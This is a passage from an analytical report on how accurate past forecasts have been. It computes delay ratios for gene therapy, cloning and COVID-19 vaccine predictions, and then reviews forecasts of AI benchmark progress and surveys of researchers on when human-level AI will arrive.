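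Clinical success rates also leave out some reasons products disappear. A company may run out of money or decide that a treatment for a few hundred patients will never be profitable. Bluebird and Pfizer gave up products that regulators had already approved, and companies that foresee the same difficulties may never apply for approval.

The FDA's forecast allowed too little time for clinical trials. If developers file 200 applications a year and 6–7% of the products get through all three phases, 12 to 14 products a year will eventually succeed, which is well within the predicted range. But the agency did not expect to receive 200 applications a year until 2020. The three phases usually take about two to seven years in total, not counting gaps between trials or the final review, so many of the products that entered trials in 2020 could not have been ready by 2025.

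The approvals of 2025 depended mostly on how many products had entered trials in earlier years. If we assume, for illustration, that developers filed 100 applications a year then, the same arithmetic gives about six approvals, close to the actual number. Even 200 applications don't mean 200 future products, since university researchers file some for small studies and several may concern the same treatment. The FDA may have used a more detailed calculation, but a growing pipeline can make a forecast too early even when the success rates are right.

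In 2019, Casey Quinn and colleagues at MIT projected that 30 to 60 cell and gene therapies would have treated about 350,000 American patients by 2030. The FDA's list had 32 gene therapies by August 2026, including four from before 2019. If five more were added each year, it would have about 54 by the end of 2030. The projection covered treatments with lasting effects, so it might not include all of these, but the number of products seems to be on course.

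The forecast number of patients looks much harder to reach. Only about 200 people worldwide have been treated with Casgevy, and perhaps 500 a year with Zolgensma. CAR-T therapies have reached many more people, so the total could still grow quickly. Forecasting how many patients will be treated involves assumptions about price, hospital capacity and demand, which a forecast of approvals can leave out.

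### Can experts tell which trials will succeed?

A pipeline model gives all products in the same phase the same chance of success. A study by Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University suggests that experts who know the individual treatments often can't do better.

The group asked 137 cancer specialists to estimate the probability that certain trials in their own field would achieve their main goal. The specialists' average forecast was 34%, close to the actual success rate of 40%. But they were hardly better than chance at telling which trials would succeed.

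The specialists' average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every trial. Answering 40% every time would have scored 0.24. The sample of trials was small, and cancer trials may be unusually hard to predict, because companies and funders rarely pay for a large trial if the answer seems obvious.

This result helps explain why pipeline models can work. A model can predict the number of approvals without predicting which products will succeed. The result also suggests that a company's confidence in its own product adds little information beyond the base rate. The people running a trial know more about the treatment than outside specialists do, but they also have more reason to be optimistic.

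### Forecasts that proved too late

The Delphi surveys also contain one of the clearest examples of a forecast that was too pessimistic. In the 1997 survey, the experts' median forecast for when scientists would be able to clone livestock from somatic cells, the ordinary cells of an animal's body, was 2015. In February 1997, just after the experts had replied, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from such a cell. Dolly had been born the previous July, so scientists had already cloned livestock this way when the experts made their forecast.

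An older survey did much better. In 1971 experts predicted that a technique for cloning laboratory animals from somatic cells would exist by 2000, and researchers in Hawaii announced cloned mice in 1998. The early forecast may have been lucky, but the comparison shows that more recent knowledge does not always improve a forecast. By the 1990s, years of failed experiments had led many biologists to doubt that mammals could be cloned from adult cells.

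Yokoo partly blames the method. A median hides the answers of the few people who expect a breakthrough soon, and the second round encourages them to change their minds. Some respondents in 1997 may have known that cloning was close without affecting the published date. Publishing the full range of answers would help if readers also looked at the early dates.

The problem may extend beyond cloning. In the 1992 survey, experts predicted that 46 life science topics would be realized after 2010. Assessors judged that 29 of them had been at least partly realized by the end of 2009, compared with one or two such topics in energy and in space. Yokoo concludes that experts may be too quick to assume that advances in biology will take a long time. Counting partial success weakens this conclusion, because researchers can nearly always point to some progress on a broad goal such as understanding human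 emotion.

COVID-19 vaccines are a better test because their dates are clear. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. In March Anthony Fauci, who led infectious disease research at the NIH, said a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Many people thought this too optimistic, since the mumps vaccine, the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years.

That June, Kimmelman's group asked 28 vaccine specialists when the general public would be able to get a vaccine. Their median best guess was September or October 2021, and their median earliest and latest likely dates were June 2021 and July 2022. Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, and all American adults became eligible for one by 19 April 2021. Even the median earliest date was about two months too late for the United States.

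The specialists were forecasting general availability, so April is the fair comparison. Comparing their best guess with the British authorization would make the error look about twice as large as it was. The specialists were also much closer than anyone who had relied on the history of earlier vaccines. That outside view would have been badly wrong because conditions had changed so much.

Governments paid companies to build up production before anyone knew whether the Covid-19 vaccines worked. Developers overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another. The virus was spreading so fast that large trials quickly recorded enough infections to produce a result. Scientists had also spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing vaccines made from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions inside a cell, so counting development time from January 2020 leaves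 out much of the work.

Dolly and the vaccines both followed this kind of hidden preparation. The Scottish team had been refining its cloning methods for years, and few of the Japanese respondents could have known how far it had got. Preparation shortens the wait only if it has solved the hardest problem. Gene therapy researchers in 1990 also had years of work behind them, but they still lacked a vector that could deliver genes safely.

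Both forecasts were also about events that a single team could bring about. If ten teams work independently and each has a 15% chance of success within a year, each will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. An expert who pictures a typical project will therefore predict too late a date for the first success. Several vaccine developers were working at once in 2020. By contrast, the 1992 forecast of gene therapy for "many" diseases required a separate success against each disease.

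These two cases are famous because they were surprising, so they do not show how often advances arrive earlier than forecast. Their use outside the laboratory also differed greatly. Health services gave billions of vaccine doses within a year or so, because governments had already ordered them and healthy people needed only an injection. Cloning has remained a niche technique in farming.

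## What base rates can be drawn from the biotechnology record?

Published studies show how long successful drugs took to develop and how many promising discoveries led nowhere. They contain little about how far forecasters misjudged either, so we also need to calculate delay ratios from the dated predictions.

### How long successful drugs took

McNamee and colleagues measured how long drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014 took to reach approval, counting from when publications about each drug's biological target began to multiply. They used the TIME model to date this starting point for 102 of the 138 drugs, and the median date was 1974. The median time from this point was about 28 years to the start of trials and 36 years to approval. The median drug spent 8 years in trials, though some spent only 4 and others as many as 20.

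Successful gene therapies have not spent unusually long in trials. Parexel's *Analysis of 12 novel cell and gene therapies (CAGTs)* gives a median of 6.9 years from phase 1 to FDA approval for products approved between 2017 and 2022. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for the whole drug industry in 2025. The field as a whole took much longer, with gene therapy's first Western approval coming 22 years after the first approved treatment of a patient and 46 years after Tatum's 1966 proposal.

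The scientists who expected treatments within a decade may have confused the two timelines. Ten years is a sensible estimate for a product about to enter trials if the underlying technology works, but in the late 1980s gene therapy still lacked an adequate vector.

The 36-year median depends heavily on where the count begins. McNamee and colleagues compare it with the 22-year median that Eder and colleagues found for first-of-their-kind drugs. Eder's group counted from a publication that identified the target or an early version of the drug. These publications came on average 12 years after the TIME model's starting point, which accounts for most of the gap. For cancer drugs, McNamee and Ledley found an average of 44 years from the model's starting point to approval.

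People in medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced this claim through 23 papers and found that few of them were comparable. Three arrived at 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process. One of the three added together separate studies of successive stages. One stage took anywhere from 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years. Only one of the 23 papers followed research all the way to use in practice.

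The average also hides large differences between treatments. In newborn care, artificial surfactant, which keeps the lungs open, took 13 years to develop, and intravenous feeding took 21. Some treatments spread before anyone had shown that they worked. For 25 years, doctors gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution without evidence that it was effective.

Another estimate comes from a 2008 article in Science by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The researchers took 32 treatments claimed to be effective in very widely cited articles and traced each back to its first publication or patent. The median gap between that first record and the widely cited article was 24 years, and the middle half ran from 14 to 44 years.

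But some of the 32 claims were wrong. The median gap was about 17 years for claims that later studies supported or nobody challenged, and 44 years for those that later studies contradicted or weakened. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before weak studies reported large benefits from it. The 24-year figure therefore mixes real advances with exaggerated claims about old products. It also measures the time to a famous article, which may be published before or after approval.

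### How many promising discoveries became treatments

Studies that start from successful drugs cannot show how many ideas fail. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) started instead from early research. It searched six leading journals from 1979 to 1983 for articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, found 101, and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

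| Stage reached | Discoveries | Share of all 101 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising article | 101 | 100% | |
| Randomized trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| Randomized trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

The later rows are the closest published equivalent to the step from proof of concept to deployment. Of the 19 discoveries with a favourable trial, one (about 5%) was in extensive use about two decades after the original article. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 25%.

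The 2002 cut-off probably makes the record look worse than it was. If successful treatments typically need 17 to 24 years, perhaps half of the eventual successes came after 2002, and the share of discoveries licensed may since have reached 10%. It is unlikely to have risen much further, because discoveries without a published human study after 10 to 12 years seldom got one later.

A link to industry was the best predictor of whether a discovery would be tested in people. Discoveries moved into clinical experiments about eight times as fast when a company scientist was a co-author. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the projects that looked most likely to succeed.

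Ioannidis suggests in *Materializing research promises* (2004) that such results may often reflect immature science, since laboratories in the 1980s studied one or a few biological pathways in diseases that involve hundreds of genes. He notes that many researchers would instead blame medicine for failing to use good science. Gene therapy partly supports his view. Its early targets were diseases with a single known genetic cause, but researchers still lacked a good way to deliver the gene.

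### Success rates once trials begin

Most discoveries fail before reaching human trials, but even the products that get that far are unlikely to be approved. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47% of drugs passed phase 1, 28% passed phase 2 and 55% passed phase 3. Of those then submitted for approval, 92% eventually received it. Multiplying the four rates gives a drug entering phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval.

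The total is almost the same as the 6–7% implied by the FDA's general guide, but the failures come at different stages. The FDA's success rates are about 70% for phase 1 and 25–30% for phase 3. The difference affects a pipeline model because products close to approval contribute most to its forecast. With Norstella's rates, the previous section's invented pipeline of 180 products would produce about 25 approvals instead of 17.

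These rates also change over time. The Phase 1 success rate was above 75% in 2006–2008 and has since fallen below 40%. Norstella attributes part of the fall to better biological measurements, which let companies drop weak drugs sooner.

*Mapping the clinical development trajectory of cell and gene therapy products* (Elsallab, Ouvina and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest count for gene therapy. Of the 995 cell and gene therapies it covers that entered trials from 1993 to 2023, 44 had received at least one approval. Products for rare diseases did better than others, and cancer products did worse.

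NEWDIGS, a research group at Tufts Medical Center, is much more optimistic. Its *Are Cell and Gene Therapy programs a better bet?* (2023) considers only treatments with lasting effects. The group later analyzed nearly 600 trials over 35 years and found a lower success rate, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene therapies for rare diseases twice as likely to win FDA nod*. The table also includes an MIT project's estimate, which *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses to predict new products.

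| Products | Source | Chance of approval from phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs | Norstella | 6.7% |
| All cell and gene therapies | Elsallab and colleagues | 5.3% |
| All cell and gene therapies | MIT project | 10.8% |
| AAV gene therapies | Elsallab and colleagues | 13.6% |
| CAR-T therapies | Elsallab and colleagues | 13.6% |
| CAR-T and similar therapies for blood cancers | NEWDIGS, 2023 | 17.2% |
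| Gene therapies for rare diseases | NEWDIGS, 2023 | 27.6% |
| Gene therapies for rare diseases | NEWDIGS, later analysis | 19% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of reference class. The estimates for AAV and CAR-T are also uncertain, with 95% ranges from about 7% to about 25%.

Success rates also depend on how unfinished work is counted. NEWDIGS counts only completed trials whose next step is known, and warns that this may favour successes. Suppose 100 products enter phase 1, after which 20 advance, 30 officially fail and 50 remain undecided. The success rate is 40% if we exclude the undecided products and 20% if they all eventually fail. Undecided products seem to be common. *Clinical development of gene- and cell-based therapies* found that three quarters of 198 European products had been in only one trial, and that just 11% had moved to a later phase.

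In the later NEWDIGS analysis, every product that reached the application stage eventually won FDA approval. Those that failed did so earlier, and not always for medical reasons. Companies shelved three sickle cell programmes in 2023, probably because they expected Casgevy and another rival to reach the market first. A success rate therefore depends on commercial decisions as well as on whether treatments work.

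### Delay ratios for the dated forecasts

None of these figures measures forecast accuracy. The ratios below are new calculations for this report. Each is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. The table gives two ratios where people could reasonably disagree about which event fulfilled a forecast.

For forecasts of gene therapy treatments, the two events are the first Western approval, in 2012, and the first American approval for an inherited disease, in 2017. The forecast in the 1992 Delphi survey was a wait of 24 years, until 2016. The Western approval came after 20 years, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83. The American approval came after 25 years, which gives a ratio of 1.04.

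The calculations use whole years, except for the Covid-19 vaccines, which are measured in months. They use the midpoint of any predicted range, and they date the late-1980s forecasts to 1988 and the mid-1990s forecasts to 1995. "At least" means the event had not happened by the last date checked.

| Type | Forecast | Predicted wait | Ratio for earlier event | Ratio for later event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
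| Scientist | Baltimore, 1978: altered marrow cells tried in patients | 5 years | 0.4 (unauthorized attempt, 1980) | 2.4 (approved gene therapy, 1990) |
| Scientist | Unnamed, late 1980s: single-gene diseases treatable | 10 years | 2.4 (2012) | 2.9 (2017) |
| Scientist | Anderson, mid-1990s: gene therapy in regular use | 20 years | 0.85 (2012) | 1.1 (2017) |
| Scientist | Collins, about 2000: success for a few conditions | 10 years | 1.2 (2012) | 1.7 (2017) |
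| Scientist | Collins, about 2000: genome for under $1,000 | 30 years | 0.47 (2014) | Same |
| Survey | Delphi, 1971: cloned laboratory animals | 29 years | 0.93 (1998) | Same |
| Survey | Delphi, 1977: prevention of metastasis | 16 years | At least 2.1 (still awaited in 2010) | Same |
| Survey | Delphi, 1992: gene therapy for many diseases | 24 years | 0.83 (2012) | 1.04 (2017) |
| Survey | Delphi, 1997: cloned livestock | 18 years | 0 (already done) | Same |
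| Survey | Vaccine specialists, June 2020: Covid-19 vaccine for the public | 15.5 months | 0.36 (British authorization) | 0.65 (open to all American adults) |
| Official | Clinton, 2000: finished genome sequence | 3 years | 1.0 (2003) | Same |
| Official | FDA, 2019: 10 to 20 approvals a year | 6 years | At least 1.2 (not reached by late 2026) | Same |
| Official | Fauci, March 2020: Covid-19 vaccine | 15 months | 0.58 (British authorization) | 0.87 (open to all American adults) |

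The next table summarizes the results by type of forecaster.

| Type | Forecasts | Median, earlier event | Median, later event | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 5 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| Surveys | 5 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0 to at least 2.1 |
| Officials | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.58 to at least 1.2 |
| All | 13 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0 to 2.9 |

The overall medians are close to 1, so these forecasts don't show that people who predict advances in biotechnology are generally too optimistic. Individual errors were large in both directions. For the scientists, using the later event as the resolution criterion doubles the median, so the choice of criterion matters at least as much as the type of forecaster.

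Several forecasts are left out because they contain no usable number. Anderson in 1968 and the experts USA Today cited in 2021 both spoke of the "next few years", and were at least partly right. Wilson's 2012 forecast was for the same year, so the wait was too short to give a meaningful ratio. Collins's "complete transformation" of medicine has no clear resolution criterion, but few people would say it came true on time.

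For the four forecasts about gene therapy treatments, the error grows with each milestone. Their median ratio is about 0.4 if a lasting benefit in trials by 2002 counts as success, 1.0 for the first Western approval, and 1.4 for the first American approval. Three of the four forecasts were broad enough to imply routine use for many patients or diseases, which has still not arrived. If routine use is the test, their ratios are already at least 1.4, 1.55 and 3.8.

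The forecasters were predicting treatments, and a few successful patients would not have satisfied most of them, so the low ratio for trials does not mean they were too pessimistic about trials. But in 2002, someone who judged the forecasts by trial results would have thought the field was ahead of schedule, when approvals were still ten years away and routine use much further.

Four forecasts are too few to support a precise correction, but they do support a modest rule for a technology like gene therapy: an expert's date for approval may be about right, but the wait for routine use is likely to be at least half as long again. Even this rule depends on a few events. If Europe had rejected Glybera, the first Western approval of a gene therapy for an inherited disease would have been Strimvelis in 2016, and the median ratio would be 1.3 instead of 1.0.

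### Biases in these rates

People remember some forecasts much better than others. In a set of 100 unbiased forecasts, half might come true late and half early. If writers later quote 60% of the late ones and 20% of the early ones, readers will see 30 late forecasts and 10 early ones, and will conclude that three quarters of forecasts are too optimistic.

The table may also contain too many forecasts that were too pessimistic, since the three about cloned livestock and Covid-19 vaccines are famous for that error. Without them, the median for all forecasts rises from 0.85 to 0.97 for the earlier events, and from 1.04 to about 1.1 for the later ones. The conclusion hardly changes, but nobody knows how many ordinary forecasts are missing from the table.

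Technologies that never arrive are a more serious problem because they have no final delay ratio. Suppose that each of the 101 articles in the study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues had promised a licensed treatment within ten years. By October 2002, about 21 years had passed since a typical article. The 96 discoveries without a licence would each have a ratio of roughly 2.1 and rising, so the median for the whole set would be at least about 2.1. The median for the five successes alone could be well below that.

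Only two of the 13 forecasts in the table had not come true when last checked. If forecasters had made dated promises about most of the discoveries that failed, and someone had recorded them, the overall median would probably be much higher than 1.

People can also keep repeating a forecast long after its target date has begun to look doubtful. JD Supra's *Accessing cell and gene therapies* repeated the FDA's prediction that it would approve 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year by 2025, alongside figures for the 2023 pipeline. The agency approved only seven in 2023.

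Poor vectors delayed every gene therapy at once, so the four treatment forecasts are not independent tests. A standard formula for effective sample size is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the correlation here is 0.8, an illustrative guess, the four forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more quotations about gene therapy would help very little. A better test would use one or two forecasts about each of many technologies.

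Studies of approved drugs leave out the failures. McNamee and colleagues note that some technologies, such as ribozymes (RNA molecules that can cut other RNA), never produce a treatment. The 36-year median applies only to research that eventually led to a drug. If 5% of promising discoveries ever win a licence, the typical discovery is never approved.

The choice of years also makes the recent technologies in the sample look faster than they were. A target on which research took off in 1995 could appear in the sample only if a drug for it won approval by 2014, within 19 years. Slower drugs from the same period were left out.

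A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that a technology will ever succeed separately from the time it will take if it does. If a new kind of treatment has a 10% chance of eventual approval, and the median wait among treatments that succeed is 20 years, its chance of approval within 20 years is 5%. Quoting only the median would make that chance sound like 50%.

### Forecasts of other technologies

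Research on technology forecasts in general suggests that biotechnology's mix of early and late errors is normal. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that forecast events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later. They also tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy, and only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect.

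*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) explains that that study counted a forecast as successful if the delay ratio, the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, was between 0.7 and 1.3. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years met this standard, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did.

Five of the 13 biotechnology forecasts, also 38%, pass the same test whichever event we use, and the FDA's forecast is still undecided. However, several of the 13 were for more than ten years ahead, and the comparison is loose because the biotechnology sample is tiny and far from random. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their results don't cover predictions as long-range as the 1992 Delphi survey's.

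Forecasts about computing have done better than most. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the list, and they considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field, including health and biotechnology. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving re-examined Kahn and Wiener's book in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from The Year 2000* and considered Albright's method reasonable.

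Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because its capabilities were already rising and its costs falling steadily in 1967. The record of genetics fits this explanation. Forecasts about DNA sequencing, which already worked and was steadily getting cheaper, did better than forecasts about gene therapy. Predictability can therefore vary widely even within one field.

Kott and Perconti found a similar advantage for information technology in military forecasts. They collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed and gave partial credit for those that were close. The average score was 0.76. Technologies for sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

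These scores are much higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-term forecasts, mainly because the test was easier. A technology counted if it existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. The researchers also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" and left out statements too vague to judge. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict. The late-1980s expectation for gene therapy would count as correct under the same rule, because a treatment existed by 2020.

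The military study also tested capability more than deployment. A forecast could count as correct if a working system had passed its tests, even if no army used it regularly. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because whether a weapon is adopted may depend on whether a war breaks out, which technology forecasters cannot be expected to foresee.

One project, TechCast, does forecast adoption. Its experts predict when 30% of potential users in industrialized countries will have a technology. For forecasts ten years ahead, TechCast reports average errors of three years in one direction and one year in the other. That would be far better than gene therapy's record, but the figures come from TechCast's own checks.

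## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Twentieth-century predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were usually much too early. Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests. Forecasts of AI use have a separate record, since a system can score well on tests without anyone using it.

### Early promises

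In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would fool 30% of questioners into thinking it was human. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took 39 years instead of ten, which is a delay ratio of 3.9.

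Later forecasters often named a date about two decades away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The data did not support a popular theory that forecasters pick a date near the end of their lives.

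A spreadsheet error also led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains and both men accept. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, 54% of predictions from researchers working on general AI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 36% overall. The cluster is therefore real, but strongest among the people most committed to building general AI.

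Forecasts that keep putting human-level AI 20 years away have the same fault as the Japanese forecasts for preventing metastasis. They may also misrepresent what most researchers thought, because enthusiasts are more likely to publish predictions. When the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed a lecture audience in the early 1970s, most respondents seem to have expected human-level AI to take more than 40 years.

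In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider most other AI forecasts poor, perhaps because human-level AI has no measure comparable to a chess rating.

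### Paid forecasters and the MATH test

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would achieve on four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per question and gave probability distributions. In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

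| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for the first year and did not expect about 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. Google then released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the first year's forecasts. If Google had released it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

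For both MATH and MMLU, the results fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions, so the probabilities were wrong as well as the medians. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without the limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, predicted MATH scores for 2026 without such a limit and gave only about a one in four chance of exceeding 50.3% even by then.

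Forecasters might have done better by looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier tests. One reader of Steinhardt's article pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Early scores on a new test may be low simply because few people have tried to improve them.

The following year's forecasts were better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give about 74%. Two tests are too few to separate skill from luck, but they show that people could make reasonable forecasts after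 seeing one large jump.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with very good records in earlier forecasting contests). They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then revised their forecasts. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

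| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025.

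If the first three rows give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's answers would average about 50% over many tests. The experts' answers average 30% and the superforecasters' 12%. So the experts' medians were too low, but they considered all three scores plausible. Two of the three were in the top tenth of the superforecasters' range, which suggests that their probabilities were miscalibrated too.

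The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models improved all four results. If the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters were probably miscalibrated, while the experts may have been well calibrated and seen an unlikely outcome.

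The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Both technologies require companies to build expensive plants, whereas a new AI model can raise a test score on the day of its release.

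### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers several times about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2016 survey and found that the median year for a 50% chance of this was 2058. The paper's own 2019 survey of 296 researchers used a slightly different definition and found a median of 2060.

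*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2022 survey with the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one year, the median forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. The median for a related question about the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts yet, but there are reasons to give them little weight. The two questions describe similar futures, yet their medians were 69 years apart in 2023. Wording also has a large effect. In the 2019 survey, researchers who were asked in what year the chance would reach a given level gave much earlier dates than those who were asked what the chance would be by a given year.

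Individual researchers did not revise their views consistently either. Zhang and colleagues recontacted 49 people from the 2016 survey and found that their combined median forecast for the final goal had moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could be chance in so small a group. Forecasts for several nearer milestones became earlier. For example, the expected date for an AI to write a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

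### The yearly surveys

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked the public to predict the year's AI progress, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the actual gain by the predicted gain, so a figure above 1 means the median forecast was too low.

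| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

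These forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021. They were too low for Cybench, where some respondents ignored the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look like good hackers. They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, where some respondents assumed that a steeply rising score would keep rising almost to the maximum.

The respondents probably expected faster progress than most researchers did, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected human-level AI sooner were no better than the others at predicting the year's scores. Predicting next year's scores accurately also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for the next decade.

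Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median estimates have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would have scored, but three questions are too few to show much about calibration.

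AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take a new survey, which cannot be fully scored until the year ends. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has already checked her own predictions for 2026. In January she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the first group and one of the second.

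By 13 August, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several got perfect scores. They could probably also make a simple visual novel, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). They seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film, but no one had clearly shown an AI organizing a child's birthday party. The only harder task AI had arguably completed was writing a publishable mathematics paper, since it had proved new results but might not explain them well enough. Cotra thinks progress has been 30–50% faster than she predicted, but the probabilities she gave her ten predictions may still turn out to be well calibrated.

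Her forecast for software was less accurate. The research group METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. In January the best model could complete about half of tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains that by March she considered this much too low.

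### A panel of experts

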